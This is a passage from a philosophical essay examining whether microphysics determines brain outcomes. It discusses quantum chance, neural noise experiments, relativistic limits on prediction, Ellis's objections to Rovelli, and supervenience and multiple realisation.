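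They argue against universal determinism using Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, σ*ₓ*σ*ₚ* ≥ *ħ*/2, where σ*ₓ* and σ*ₚ* are the spreads in a particle's position and momentum. No particle has exact values of both, so they conclude that there is no complete state that could determine the future. They take this to be a fact about the world, not just about measurement, and cite the energy that remains in matter even at absolute zero. They add that wavefunction collapse appears to be random. They reject the many-worlds interpretation because they think it does not explain why only one result occurs in the universe we experience.

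The quantum case against determinism is weaker than it looks. The uncertainty principle rules out a classical microstate, but the quantum state ψ is definite. In pilot-wave theory, particles have exact positions, and measurements still obey Heisenberg's limits. A defender of many worlds can say that each person sees only one result because each belongs to one branch. Universal determinism is false if collapse is real, but nobody has established that collapse is real.

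Potter and colleagues then consider what they call "Las Vegas arguments" for classical determinism, according to which what happens in the quantum realm stays there. One is that classical physics proved determinism. They reply by citing the historian Marij van Strien, who found that determinism was more an expectation than a result, and that by the late nineteenth century many physicists treated it as a working rule. Another is that random events cancel out in large numbers, just as the temperature of a gas stays steady while its molecules move randomly. Potter and colleagues accept this for planetary orbits over ordinary timescales, but not for systems that magnify small differences, which they think include brains. They are right that the inference does not hold in general, because averaging works best when the parts act independently, and neurons constantly trigger one another.

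They object to determinism-plus-randomness because it assumes that determinism is the normal state of affairs and that chance only occasionally interrupts it. They concede that there is little evidence that single quantum events can generally influence a neuron's firing, and no evidence, at least in mammals, that decisions are generally sensitive to single spikes. In their alternative, "pervasive indefiniteness", nothing has perfectly exact properties. A large biological molecule in water undergoes about 10¹⁴ collisions a second, each slightly indefinite, and chaotic dynamics magnify the results. On this view, the present always leaves the future underdetermined, and the future becomes gradually less definite the further ahead it lies, rather than splitting into distinct paths.

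Potter and colleagues also conclude that the microscopic laws are not, in Carroll's phrase, "causally comprehensive", and that a living thing's organisation helps determine what happens. Indefiniteness alone does not support this, because an indefinite future can still have exact probabilities. They agree that the Schrödinger equation predicts frequencies very accurately, at least for simple systems. For organisation to add to what the microscopic laws determine, it would have to change the probabilities while the complete microstate stayed the same. They do not claim that it does, and say that it adds constraints without changing the laws.

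### Classical physics without exact numbers

Much of the case against classical determinism comes from a debate about numerical precision. *Superluminal Transformations and Indeterminism* (2026) restates the two assumptions that classical determinism requires: the equations have a unique solution for each starting state, and the starting state is infinitely precise.

The philosopher John Norton challenged uniqueness in *Causation as Folk Science* (2003). A point-like ball rests on top of a frictionless dome, whose shape is such that Newton's law becomes, in suitable units,

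d²*r*/d*t*² = √*r*,

where *r* is the ball's distance from the top. The ball can stay at *r* = 0 for ever. But it can also stay there until any moment *T* and then move according to *r* = (*t* − *T*)⁴/144, so it may start to slide at any time, in any direction, with nothing to set it off. Newton's laws supply no probabilities for these possibilities, so the dome violates even the weaker form of step 2. It requires a perfectly rigid surface with infinite curvature at its tip, however, and nobody could make one out of atoms. The example reveals a gap in Newton's equations, but it has little bearing on brains.

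Del Santo and Gisin argue that physical quantities don't have infinitely precise values. Written in binary, an exact length has infinitely many digits, and for almost all real numbers no rule generates them. An exact length would therefore carry infinite information, and they hold that a finite volume can contain only a finite amount. In chaotic systems, distant digits eventually affect the outcome. The simplest example is a process that drops the first digit at each step and moves the rest one place to the left. After 99 steps, the hundredth digit comes first. If that digit had no value at the start, the starting state did not determine the outcome.

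They consider some simpler replacements for real numbers and find them wanting. If every number stops after *n* digits, then *n* depends on the units. If only fractions are allowed, no square can have sides of exactly one unit, because its diagonal would be √2, and in any case a fraction's digits are all determined. They prefer *finite information quantities*. In one of these, the digit in place *j* has a propensity *q*ⱼ, an objective tendency to take the value 1. The leading digits have propensities of 0 or 1 and are settled, while distant ones have a propensity of ½. Each digit contributes

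*I*ⱼ = 1 − *H*(*q*ⱼ)

bits of information, where *H* measures unpredictability, and the total must be finite. A settled digit contributes one bit, a digit with propensity 0.3 about 0.12 bits, and a completely random digit none.

The concrete version of this scheme makes the digits independent of one another, but Luca Callegaro and colleagues found that a change of units can destroy that independence. If a length of less than a yard has completely random binary digits when measured in yards, its value in feet is between 0 and 3. The twos digit and the ones digit then cannot both be 1, so knowing one gives information about the other. Del Santo and Gisin (2020), in *Reply to a "Comment on 'Physics without determinism'"*, concede the point and suggest a repair in which nature produces a new random bit at every instant and the *n*th digit follows the majority of the last *k* bits. Neighbouring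 digits then share some of their bits, so they are correlated from the start. What sets *k* remains an open question.

Kwok (2020) makes a more basic objection in *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?*. A pencil has a definite length, but the length is not itself a number. The number depends on the unit, so a determinist need not believe that any string of digits exists in the pencil. Kwok is right about the digits, but the ratio between the lengths of two pencils is the same in all units, and the determinist does need that ratio to be exact. Kwok leaves open whether an exact physical quantity would contain infinite information.

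Potter and colleagues call exact values a violation of physical law. Del Santo and Gisin more cautiously offer an interpretation of classical physics that makes the same predictions as the standard one, and conclude that the results of classical physics fit either a deterministic or an indeterministic framework. If the propensities in their proposal are ordinary probabilities that follow a law, the full list of them is the microstate, and the weaker form of step 2 still holds. But Del Santo and Gisin do not require propensities to obey all the usual axioms of probability, and they have no explicit law for how propensities change.

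### Heat, ion channels and quantum chance

Even if the laws of physics contain real chance, it may not matter to neurons. Many people think decoherence prevents it from affecting them. When a system is in two states at once, the states can interfere with each other, as waves do. Decoherence is the process by which contact with surrounding molecules or light quickly makes this interference undetectable. In *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a neuron that was both firing and not firing would decohere in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and even a much smaller structure inside it in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neural signals are far slower, taking a thousandth of a second or more.

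These figures are strong evidence against the idea that neurons compute with quantum superpositions, but they do not show that chance disappears. After decoherence, "firing" and "not firing" behave like separate alternatives, each with its Born probability, and decoherence does not select one of them. Potter and colleagues correctly make this point against the Las Vegas arguments.

Chance is most likely to enter at ion channels and synapses. Ion channels are proteins in a neuron's membrane that let charged atoms through, and they open and close irregularly. At a synapse, where one neuron passes a signal to another, an arriving spike often fails to release any of the chemical messenger. Braun (2021), in *Stochasticity Versus Determinacy in Neurobiology*, argues that ion channels bring randomness into the brain at the lowest level of its information processing. Ellis starts at a smaller scale,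 with the fast-moving water molecules that hit each molecular machine in a cell about every 10⁻¹³ seconds. He concludes that the details of the initial data are lost and that this "undoes Laplacian determinism".

A biologist who models an ion channel leaves out the surrounding water molecules and treats their collisions with the channel as random, but a complete microstate includes every water molecule. If molecules moved like classical billiard balls, their positions and velocities would determine each collision, as Laplace held. Irreducible chance would remain even for someone who had tracked everything. Clarke (2012), in *The limits of brain determinacy*, notes that genes cannot control the molecular movements caused by heat. This is evidence against genetic determinism, but because genes are only a tiny part of a microstate, it doesn't show that the full microstate leaves those movements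 undetermined.

Weber (2005), in *Indeterminism in Neurobiology*, accepts that a single molecular event could realistically make the difference to a neural process. He denies that this establishes indeterminism, because it is unclear whether quantum uncertainty affects such events, and because deterministic and indeterministic models can both account for ion channel behaviour. In an earlier conference paper, Weber (2004) argued that anyone who accepts supervenience and still wants indeterminism in the nervous system has to find it in quantum mechanics.

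Researchers have looked for quantum effects in ion channels and synapses. *Human Creativity and Consciousness* describes calculations by Johann Summhammer and colleagues on potassium ions, which pass through the narrowest part of a channel faster than the classical equations seem to allow. In the calculations, each ion spreads out like a wave, and its front part alters the electrical barriers so that the rest can get through. *From the origins to the stream of consciousness and its neural correlates* places quantum randomness at the synapse, in a mechanism that Friedrich Beck and John Eccles proposed for neurotransmitter release. *Revisiting the Quantum Brain Hypothesis*, however, quotes Christof Koch and Klaus Hepp, who hold that channels and receptors are large enough to count as classical objects. Even if Summhammer's calculations are right, they help explain how quickly ions flow but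 do not show that any particular spike depended on chance.

Thermal noise and quantum chance may not be separate, however. At body temperature a water molecule has a quantum wavelength of about 0.02 nanometres, roughly a tenth of its own width. Its position is therefore slightly indefinite, and collisions between rounded objects magnify small offsets. After a handful of collisions, quantum mechanics probably no longer determines a single classical path. If that is right and collapse is real, much of the noise in a cell is irreducibly random, and Ellis is right that earlier states do not fix how the molecules move. Under pilot-wave theory, the same noise would be deterministic but untracked.

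### One extra spike

A channel that opens by chance can affect behaviour only if the brain magnifies the difference. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, measured this magnification in living rats. They recorded from inside neurons in the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, and found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 more in the neurons that receive its signal. By recording inside one neuron and outside others at the same time, they also detected a rise in the local firing rate after a single spike.

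If each of those 28 spikes had the same effect, the next round would bring 784. Activity in the cortex does not keep multiplying like this, so something must limit the total, but the exact pattern of spikes soon differs from what it would have been. London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, regardless of what the animal is sensing. So a chance event in one channel that tips one neuron into firing can very probably change which other neurons fire, and when.

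A change in spikes doesn't necessarily change what the animal does. A brain that computes reliably cannot depend on details that any stray spike would disrupt. London and colleagues conclude that the cortex probably relies mainly on a *rate code*, in which the number of spikes over a period, rather than their exact timing, carries the information. They rarely saw the very large, fast bursts of input that the alternative code would require. If they are right, two brains could have different spikes and still reach the same decision.

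Other experiments have found less noise. In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons* (1995), Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. When the current was steady, the spike times varied from one trial to the next. When it fluctuated as natural input does, the neurons repeated their spikes to within a millisecond. The mechanism that generates spikes is therefore quite reliable, and most of the variability in a living brain probably comes from the input to neurons.

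Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, found that neurons fired precisely in awake mice that were feeling objects with their whiskers. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came in brief windows just after a touch. The number of spikes also varied less than in a Poisson process, in which spikes occur independently of one another and the variance of their number equals the mean. A Poisson neuron that averaged 0.4 spikes per touch would have a variance of 0.4. The smallest variance possible with that average is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, because a neuron cannot fire 0.4 of a spike on every touch. The neurons often reached the minimum for their average. Cortical noise depends on which layer one records from and on what the animal is doing.

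In *Behavioural Report of Single Neuron Stimulation in Somatosensory Cortex* (2008), Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht trained rats to respond to weak electrical stimulation of the barrel cortex, then stimulated just one neuron. On average, this induced a response in about 5 per cent of trials. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* reports that stimulating a single neuron in the motor cortex can even move a whisker. But *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* describes the stimulus in the detection experiment as a rapid train of spikes, so it was much stronger than one stray spike. The rats had also been trained for this task. The experiment shows that one neuron can affect a borderline detection, but nobody has shown that a single ion channel can change an everyday decision, such as whether to take an umbrella.

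Predicting decisions from brain activity also would not settle whether brains are deterministic. Roskies and Nahmias (2016), in *"Local determination", even if we could find it*, discuss a brain-imaging study in which activity up to ten seconds beforehand predicted which of two buttons a person would press with 57 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. The errors could be due to the scanner or to chance, so the result is compatible with both determinism and indeterminism. Roskies and Nahmias argue that determinism requires laws without exceptions, which we should expect from physics, not neuroscience.

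### Specific events and their probabilities

Ellis needs only one clear case to show that microphysics does not fix every outcome, and he uses cosmic rays, which can damage astronauts' brains. Physicists cannot derive when an excited atom will emit a high-energy photon, so they cannot derive whose thoughts the damage will change. Ellis admits that this affects few people, but if quantum chance is real, one such case is enough to refute determinism about brain outcomes.

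That does not affect Rovelli's weaker claim about probabilities. Ellis demands an account of specific events ("Statistics don't cut it") and points out that Rovelli's emails contained rational arguments, not "a statistical jumble of letters or words". This reply overlooks that a probability distribution can strongly favour coherent sentences. Rovelli's brain state at the start of a sentence might have made a coherent sentence 99.99 per cent likely, with that probability divided between two ways of making the same point. Del Santo and Gisin, who favour indeterminism themselves, warn against confusing it with lawlessness.

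Ellis's own view also has trouble meeting the demand to account for specific events. If an outcome is irreducibly chancy, nothing settles it in advance, not even the person's reasons. If reasons instead change the odds from those the complete microstate gives, the Born rule is wrong about brains. Ellis cannot easily accept that, because he grants that quantum theory strictly predicts the statistics and that context does not alter the basic laws. If reasons do not change the odds, they add nothing to what the microstate already contains.

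In their emails, Rovelli pressed Ellis on whether higher levels select which quantum outcomes become actual, in addition to the quantum amplitudes. The closest Ellis's paper comes to an answer is that living things use randomness. A molecular machine receives kicks from all sides and uses the favourable ones. This is true and important in biology, but the machine can do it because of its structure, which is part of the microstate. Someone with the complete microstate and unlimited computing power could calculate the chance that the machine will move forward in the next millisecond without knowing what the movement is for.

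Higher levels might instead determine individual outcomes without changing the overall frequencies. This would be hard to do across many events, because a quantum state also fixes the probabilities of combinations. Suppose each of a thousand channels opened half the time, as the Born rule predicted, but they all opened together whenever this served the person's purposes. They would then open together more often than the quantum state predicts. The physicist Schilling has proposed experiments to test whether unknown principles of order operate in complex systems within the limits of quantum uncertainty. No such test is possible for a single unrepeatable decision, because one event has no frequency, so a defender of step 2 has to extrapolate from simpler systems.

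In its weaker form, the argument from closure fixes only how likely the person at the door was to take the umbrella. The probability could be close to 1 for someone who always heeds the forecast, and close to ½ for someone who is wavering. Over longer periods, the weaker claim leaves far more outcomes possible. Potter and colleagues argue that the early universe could not have held enough information to determine the invention of the iPhone or each choice that a person makes. This is an objection to Laplace's determinism, but Rovelli can agree that the early universe determined none of these things and still hold that it gave each of them a definite, extremely small probability.

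## How much of the world the starting state must include

The laws fix outcomes, or their chances, only given a complete starting state. Step 3 of the argument from closure is that the starting microstate includes everything that can reach the brain before the outcome occurs. The brain's microstate alone does not meet this condition. At seven o'clock the person at breakfast has not heard the forecast, and nothing in their head determines whether it will mention rain.

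### Brains as open systems

Here, a system is *closed* if nothing from outside affects it during the period in question, and *open* if something does. Ellis (2020) points out in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* that physicists go to great expense to make their systems nearly closed. They shield and cool the apparatus. Neutrinos and gravitational waves still get in, but they have too little effect to matter. A living thing cannot survive this kind of isolation for long, because it has to take in food and oxygen and get rid of waste and heat.

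Even the particles that make up a system change. Ellis uses Alwyn Scott's example of a candle flame. The molecules in the flame now are different from those in it a minute ago, so no law could give the positions and speeds of the current molecules from the earlier ones alone. Bodies replace their material more slowly. Ellis says they replace all of it in seven years. That is too strong, since most neurons in the cortex keep the DNA they had in infancy, but much of the body's other material does turn over.

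Sensory information reaches the brain faster than new molecules do. Witnessing a car crash or a ball smashing a window changes the brain's later states. Let *b* be the microstate of the brain at seven, and *e* everything that enters it between seven and eight. Ellis is plainly right that *b* alone does not determine the brain's state at eight, because that state also depends on *e*.

Ellis adds that brains learn, and he relies on Eric Kandel's account of memory. In that account, serotonin acts on the endings of a sensory neuron and makes them release more transmitter, which strengthens the synapse. Longer-lasting memories require the cell to switch on a series of genes, and other genes set a threshold that an experience must pass before this happens. Ions therefore flow through slightly different connections at eight than at seven.

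### Emergence at a time and over time

Ellis uses these facts to distinguish two cases by comparing how long we follow the particles (δ*t*) with how long the structures that channel them take to change (δ*T*). If δ*t* is much shorter than δ*T*, we have *synchronic emergence*, or emergence at a time. A spike lasts about a millisecond, while a lasting change in a synapse takes minutes or hours, so someone who follows the ions through a single spike can treat the wiring as fixed. If δ*t* is as long as δ*T* or longer, the structures change along the way, and we have *diachronic emergence*, or emergence over time.

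Ellis concedes that Rovelli's argument is correct in the synchronic case. He denies that it works in the diachronic case, because the data from one short interval do not determine the data for the next.

The concession goes further than Ellis intends. Suppose the microstate settles what the particles do for one millisecond. Then it also settles the microstate at the start of the next millisecond, including any tiny change in the synapses, since synapses consist of particles too. An hour is 3.6 million such steps. Only something that arrives from outside can break the chain. (If the laws give only probabilities, these combine from step to step in the same way.)

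If a person in a perfectly sealed room spent an hour silently rehearsing a half-remembered poem, their synapses would change even though nothing had crossed the walls. Learning explains how something that once came in can affect a brain for decades, but it adds no new source of influence, so it is not a separate objection to step 3.

### Enlarging the starting state

Rovelli's starting state includes the brain's surroundings as well as the brain. It needs to include much less than the whole universe, although Ellis calls this approach the "whole universe gambit".

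Nothing travels faster than light. Isenberg (2016), in *General Relativity, Time, and Determinism*, explains what follows for electric and magnetic fields. To determine the fields at one place at a later time, we need to know the present fields only in the region from which light could get there by then. The fields outside that region are "completely irrelevant". Matter obeys the same limit, according to *Determinism and general relativity* (2020), if it meets a standard condition that roughly means energy never flows faster than light. For a period *t*, then, the starting state must cover a ball around the brain with radius

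*R* = *ct*,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second.

| Period to be fixed | Radius of the ball | What the ball contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 300,000 km | The whole Earth, but not the Moon |
| 1 hour | 1.08 billion km | The Sun and the planets out to Jupiter |
| 1 day | 26 billion km, or 173 times the distance from Earth to Sun | All the planets |
| 20 years | 20 light-years | Roughly a hundred stars |

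The volume grows with the cube of the time, so the ball for twenty years is about 400 billion times as large as the ball for a day.

Nearly everything in these balls will make no noticeable difference to the brain, but we cannot leave out the distant parts just because their influence is weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Mary, who notices a bright blue star, Sirius, and decides to stay outdoors a little longer. A month earlier, the light she saw was still far outside the solar system. The ball for one month contains that light, although it does not reach Sirius itself. Ellis suggests that for events on Earth a region as wide as the Earth's distance from the Sun might be enough, because so little energy arrives from further away. That region may be adequate for calculating the planet's heat, but it would leave out the light Mary saw.

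The ball is an open system. Light and dust cross its surface from the first instant, but they cannot reach the centre before the period ends. The defender of step 3 therefore doesn't need a closed system, or any claim about whether the universe is closed.

This makes step 3 easier to satisfy in relativity than in Newton's physics, which has no speed limit. *Prediction in General Relativity* (Geroch 1977) describes two Newtonian rockets that bounce a small mass back and forth between them, faster and faster, until both have escaped to infinity in a finite time. Newton's laws also allow the reverse, in which objects that were not in the starting state rush in from infinity. So even a complete description of Newtonian space at the start would not guarantee what happens next.

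In pilot-wave theory, however, distant events can affect a particle instantly, so exact outcomes may depend on what lies outside the ball, though the probabilities do not. The equations of general relativity also have some strange solutions. In one that Kurt Gödel discovered, paths through time loop back on themselves, and no region fixes what happens later anywhere. Isenberg notes that nobody has detected such a breakdown in our universe, and thinks it most practical to ignore these solutions. That seems safe for brains on Earth, where gravity is weak.

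### Too late to predict

Because nothing travels faster than light, the starting state needs to include only a finite ball of space around the brain. The same limit prevents an observer from predicting the brain's future with certainty. Predicting what a brain will do in the next second requires data from up to 300,000 kilometres away, and a report from that distance takes a second to arrive. Geroch imagines an observer who sends out helpers to record everything in a region, but by the time they return with their notes, the event has happened. A longer period gives the observer more time, but some of the necessary data are then correspondingly further away.

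Deery and Nahmias illustrate the same limit in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* with a chain of 5,000 dominoes. The last domino should trip a switch 500 seconds after the first one falls, lighting a "Happy New Year" sign at midnight. But as the first domino falls, a flare leaves the Sun, and its radiation reaches Earth 500 seconds later and disables the switch. If the laws are deterministic, the state of everything within 150 million kilometres when the first domino fell already fixed that the sign would stay dark. Nobody standing by the dominoes could have known this in advance, no matter how much physics they knew or how fast they could calculate. Laplace's intelligence could escape this limit only if it learned the state of distant regions without waiting for a signal.

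Manchak (2008), in *Is Prediction Possible in General Relativity?*, proves that people can predict their own future only in a closed universe, which here means one whose space is finite but has no edge, like the surface of a sphere. In theory, an observer in some closed universes can eventually collect data from everywhere.

McCoy (2017), in *Prediction in General Relativity*, objects that such arguments against prediction depend on an implausible notion of prediction. They do not undermine ordinary forecasts. Astronomers predict eclipses without ruling out every object that might be heading for the Moon, and a spouse can still be nearly sure about the umbrella. But Laplace promised certainty, and the data needed for it would arrive too late even in a perfectly deterministic world like ours.

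If physics determines what you will do beyond the next moment, it does so through the state of an enormous region, of which your head is a tiny part. The popular claim that the atoms in your head determine what you will do is therefore false over anything longer than a moment.

### Microbes and other people

Ellis gives five reasons why including the surroundings in the starting state still fails to fix what brains do: quantum chance, the many microstates that can realise one thought, chaotic weather, microbes and social life. The first three have little to do with the size of the starting state, while microbes and social life concern what the surroundings contain.

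Each person carries an immense number of microbes, and those in the gut affect the brain. Researchers have linked them to conditions including anxiety and Parkinson's disease. Viruses from elsewhere can also change what people think and do, as COVID-19 did, and nobody can predict how a virus will mutate. Ellis's example is HIV, which has about 10,000 units in its genetic sequence and miscopies about one in 10,000, an average of one mutation per copy. He concludes that every copy will have at least one mutation, but if the errors are independent, about 37 per cent of copies will have none.

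The enlarged state includes all of this. The ball for a tenth of a second contains the whole Earth, with every virus on it and every molecule that might jostle a virus while it is being copied. Which mutation occurs may be a matter of chance, but that is the objection from quantum chance again. Ellis even writes that the detailed microstates everywhere determine the statistics of the mutations, though not the particular ones that occur, which is Rovelli's position.

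Ellis considers social life the most important of the five in practice. Brains constantly respond to other brains, each of which is an open system, and to things like money, laws and passports. When a government orders a lockdown, millions of people change their plans, and the flow of ions and the connections between neurons in their brains change too.

A group of open systems can be less open than its members. If two people talk in the sealed room, neither brain's microstate fixes that brain's future, because its future also depends on what the other person says. But those words come from inside the room, and the state of the whole room includes both speakers. The same is true of a parliament if the starting state covers a large enough ball.

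Even if a law or a sum of money is not a physical thing, a large enough ball will include the physical states through which it has its effects. Ellis discusses a cash machine that limits how much a customer can withdraw, according to an agreement with the bank. The agreement is abstract, yet it controls the flow of electrons in the machine. But he also quotes a statement from his paper with Drossel that every relevant abstract variable has "physical counterparts". The limit affects the machine because the bank's computers store it. If they stored a different limit, their microstate would be different.

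Ellis comes close to conceding the point on social life. He traces the unpredictability of policy decisions to the events that trigger them, such as a cyclone or an outbreak, and says that Rovelli's view of the wider world could hold "if it were not for the random nature of the trigger events". Social life is then a route by which randomness from elsewhere reaches brains. Social life makes the outcome much harder to track, but it adds nothing that the enlarged state omits.

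### Closure across levels

Ellis arranges the world in nine levels, from particle physics at the bottom, through atoms, biomolecules, cells, organs and individuals, to society and the natural environment. He calls a set of levels causally closed if the laws at each level, together with the influences between levels, determine the later state of all of them from the starting data. He notes that the physicist's version of closure is a special case, in which the starting data describe only the lowest level and everything else follows.

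Ellis thinks that, strictly, closure in the real world requires data for all nine levels. In practice smaller sets of levels come close, which he calls *effective causal closure*. A cell is one example, because it makes and maintains the parts that keep it going. Another is the human body, whose cells make up the heart and lungs but would die within minutes without the blood these organs supply. Because people depend so heavily on one another, he suggests that the proper unit for human beings also includes society. Such closure holds only while the environment behaves more or less as usual, and a pandemic can break it.

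This idea is useful, but it answers a different question from Rovelli's. Ellis asks what a cell or a person needs to keep functioning, while Rovelli asks whether a complete microstate and the laws determine everything that happens next. The heart and its cells can depend on each other as Ellis describes even if the particles of both, and of everything around them, determine what happens next.

The two sides do disagree about whether the lowest level supplies enough data. Ellis accepts that the microstate fixes the higher levels at any one moment, and this counts against him here. Data for all nine levels would therefore contain no more information than data for the lowest. For example, the complete microstate of the ball would already determine whether a heart in it was beating or a government in it had ordered a lockdown.

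Ellis replies that nobody, in theory or in practice, sets data at the lowest level. He says we set them at a high level and let the particles take any of the many arrangements that fit. But when someone heats a gas to a chosen temperature without choosing where its molecules go, the molecules are still in definite physical states. Ellis also says physicists forget their own part in arranging the experiments that make a single level look self-sufficient. This is a fair point about a small experiment, because somebody outside has to prepare the apparatus and keep disturbances away. But in the enlarged state, the physicist is inside the ball too, and nothing beyond its surface can interfere in time.

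## Whether fixing the particles fixes thoughts and actions

If the first three steps hold, they fix the microstate of the person at the front door at eight o'clock, or the chances of each possible microstate, but they don't cover the decision about the umbrella. Step 4, that no brain outcome can differ without a microphysical difference, connects the particles to that decision. Ellis accepts that a microstate fixes the higher levels at the same moment, but some of his objections still bear on how thoughts relate to particles.

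### What supervenience requires

In *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield defines supervenience for a collection of objects with two sets of properties, which we can call lower and higher. The higher properties supervene on the lower ones if any two objects that match in all their lower properties also match in all their higher ones. In the usual example, if two pictures have the same colour at every point, one cannot be better composed than the other.

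In emails that Ellis published, Rovelli used an example from chess. He imagined two planets where everything looks the same, except that players on one may castle after moving the king and players on the other may not. He argued that the rules could not differ if the microphysics were the same, because different rules mean different memories in the players' brains, and therefore different synapses.

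The example is convincing, but it relies on the evidence that brains store memories physically, so someone who thought that souls store them would reject it. The two planets must differ somewhere in their particles, but not necessarily in the particles of every player. A player who has forgotten the castling rule still has to obey it, because other players remember it and rule books contain it.

Supervenience does not imply identity. On flat ground, the length of a pole's shadow cannot change unless the pole's height or the sun's angle changes, but the shadow is neither the pole nor the sun. Rovelli believes something close to identity, since he says that smoking simply is a large set of microphysical configurations, but step 4 requires only a weaker claim.

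Supervenience also requires less than reduction. In *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, Butterfield takes reduction to mean deducing one theory from another using definitions. Reducing psychology to physics would require a finite definition of "wanting an umbrella" in terms of particles, whereas supervenience allows the definition to be infinitely long. Under certain conditions this difference disappears, because Beth's theorem in logic guarantees a finite definition whenever the lower-level terms fix the higher-level one. But a finite definition could still fill a million pages, which Butterfield points out would be useless to scientists. Our inability to define "well composed" in terms of coloured points, or "wanting an umbrella" in terms of electrons, is therefore no evidence against step 4.

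### Cancer, death and other words missing from physics

Someone who knew a complete microstate and all the laws of physics, but had no such definitions, could not deduce that the person wants an umbrella. Ellis takes this further, arguing that microphysics cannot express concepts such as smoking, cancer and death, so nobody could work out even the probability of cancer from microphysical variables alone.

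The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow, because facts can fix another fact even if it cannot be deduced from them. A list of chess pieces and their squares does not contain the word "check", but if two boards have the same list and the same rules, the white king is in check on both or neither. The philosopher Christian List gives a similar example in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*. Unemployment does not appear in quantum mechanics, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody is unemployed.

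In the notation of the argument from closure, physics supplies *T*, the rule that takes each microstate to the next, but not *σ*, the rule that assigns a higher-level state to each microstate. We need biologists and doctors to supply *σ*. Two doctors might agree about every particle in a patient whose heart is beating but whose brain has stopped working, and still disagree about whether the patient is dead. But once we have chosen a meaning for "cancer", the probability of cancer is the total probability of all the microstates that fit it, and our choice of meaning doesn't change the probability of any microstate.

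Ellis adds that we can pick out the right set of microstates only by using the higher-level concept. That is probably true in practice, and it matters for explanation, but the particles would be where they are even if nobody had the concept.

### One thought, many microstates

Ellis's other argument starts from multiple realisation. Suppose two people hear the same forecast and both come to believe that it will rain. Their synapses will change in different ways, because billions of different microscopic changes could realise that belief. Ellis concludes that incoming information cannot determine a unique microstate in a brain, even if microphysics determines all of that information.

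He is right that the *content* of the forecast does not determine a microstate, but the argument from closure starts from the exact sound waves and the exact prior state of the listener's brain, and these differ between the two people. Many pairs of whole numbers add up to ten, but if someone has written down 3 and 7, the pair is settled. In the same way, *σ* can assign one belief to billions of microstates while *T* takes the actual microstate to just one of them.

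Ellis's conclusion follows only if the brain arrives at the belief first and then selects a microstate to realise it, uninfluenced by the earlier microstate. Step 2 would then fail, but multiple realisation gives no reason to think it does. Ellis says that all these changes can be traced at the microphysical level. He thinks psychological understanding drives them, but that is a claim about what causes the changes, not about whether the earlier microstate fixes them.

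Multiple realisation raises a puzzle, which Ellis takes from Michael Silberstein and John McGeever. If physically different states can realise the same belief, why do they have the same effects on behaviour? We would normally expect different causes to have different effects.

### When two levels mesh

Butterfield provides a precise way to ask this question. Let *σ* assign each microstate to a group, or macrostate. The two levels *mesh* if *T* takes all the microstates in any one group to the same group. There is then a rule *T*\* for the macrostates alone, and for every microstate *s*

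*σ*(*T*(*s*)) = *T*\*(*σ*(*s*)).

On the left, we let the microstate evolve and then look up its group. On the right, we look up the group first and then let the group evolve. Meshing means that the two procedures always give the same group.

Four microstates are enough to show the difference. Microstates 1 and 2 form group A, and microstates 3 and 4 form group B. The table gives two possible sets of laws.

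| Microstate now | Group now | Next under the first laws | Next under the second laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 (group B) | 3 (group B) |
| 2 | A | 4 (group B) | 1 (group A) |
| 3 | B | 2 (group A) | 4 (group B) |
| 4 | B | 1 (group A) | 2 (group A) |

Under the first laws, group A always leads to group B and B always leads to A, so someone who knew only the current group could predict every later one. Under the second laws, A sometimes leads to B and sometimes stays A, depending on a detail that the grouping ignores. Each microstate still has exactly one successor, so the second system is as deterministic as the first.

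Whether levels mesh also depends on how we group the states. If we put 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, the second laws take each new group to the other, and the levels mesh again. This suggests an answer to the puzzle about beliefs. Butterfield agrees with David Papineau that in everyday life and in many sciences, selection produces the meshing. Learning, for example, tends to preserve whatever wiring makes a person respond correctly to a forecast of rain. Brains can differ in many other ways, but we group them as believing it will rain partly because they respond alike.

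A failure to mesh need not be mysterious. Butterfield's example is pilot-wave theory. If we group microstates by their quantum state, ignoring the particles' exact positions, measurements appear to change the quantum state at random, with the usual quantum probabilities. Random motion can also give rise to a deterministic law. Water molecules knock a floating grain about unpredictably, but the probability of finding it in each place changes according to a deterministic equation.

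### Branching thoughts and unbranching particles

List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, uses the second kind of system to argue that people can have more than one possible future even if particles have only one. List defines an agent's state as the state of a person and their large-scale surroundings, described in the terms of our best psychology. Many microstates realise each such state, and if some of them lead to different actions, the agent's history can branch from that state even though the history of the particles never branches.

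List counts two histories as branching only if they are the same up to some moment and then differ. This is a stricter test than the table suggests. Under the second laws, someone who knew the previous group as well as the current one could always predict the next (for instance, B always follows two As in a row). Histories could therefore branch at the start but not later.

Higher-level indeterminism can continue for ever in a larger system, such as the earlier process that drops a number's first binary digit at each step. The process is deterministic if every digit has a value from the start. But if the macrostate is just the first digit, even a record of the last thousand macrostates does not determine whether the next will be 0 or 1. List is therefore right that a deterministic lower level can support an indeterministic higher one.

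Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, objects that the branching appears only if we leave the starting microstate open. Gebharter's model has three microstates, with starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. In the umbrella case, the second and third might both count as "undecided", with the second always leading to leaving the umbrella and the third to taking it. An undecided person then has a 37.5 per cent probability (0.3/0.8) of leaving it and a 62.5 per cent probability of taking it. But in a deterministic world, the person has only one actual past. If that past led to the second microstate, the probability of leaving the umbrella is 1. Gebharter thinks that spreading the probability over several microstates could at most explain why people *feel* free. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* raises a related objection, that physical details are relevant to what an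 agent can do.

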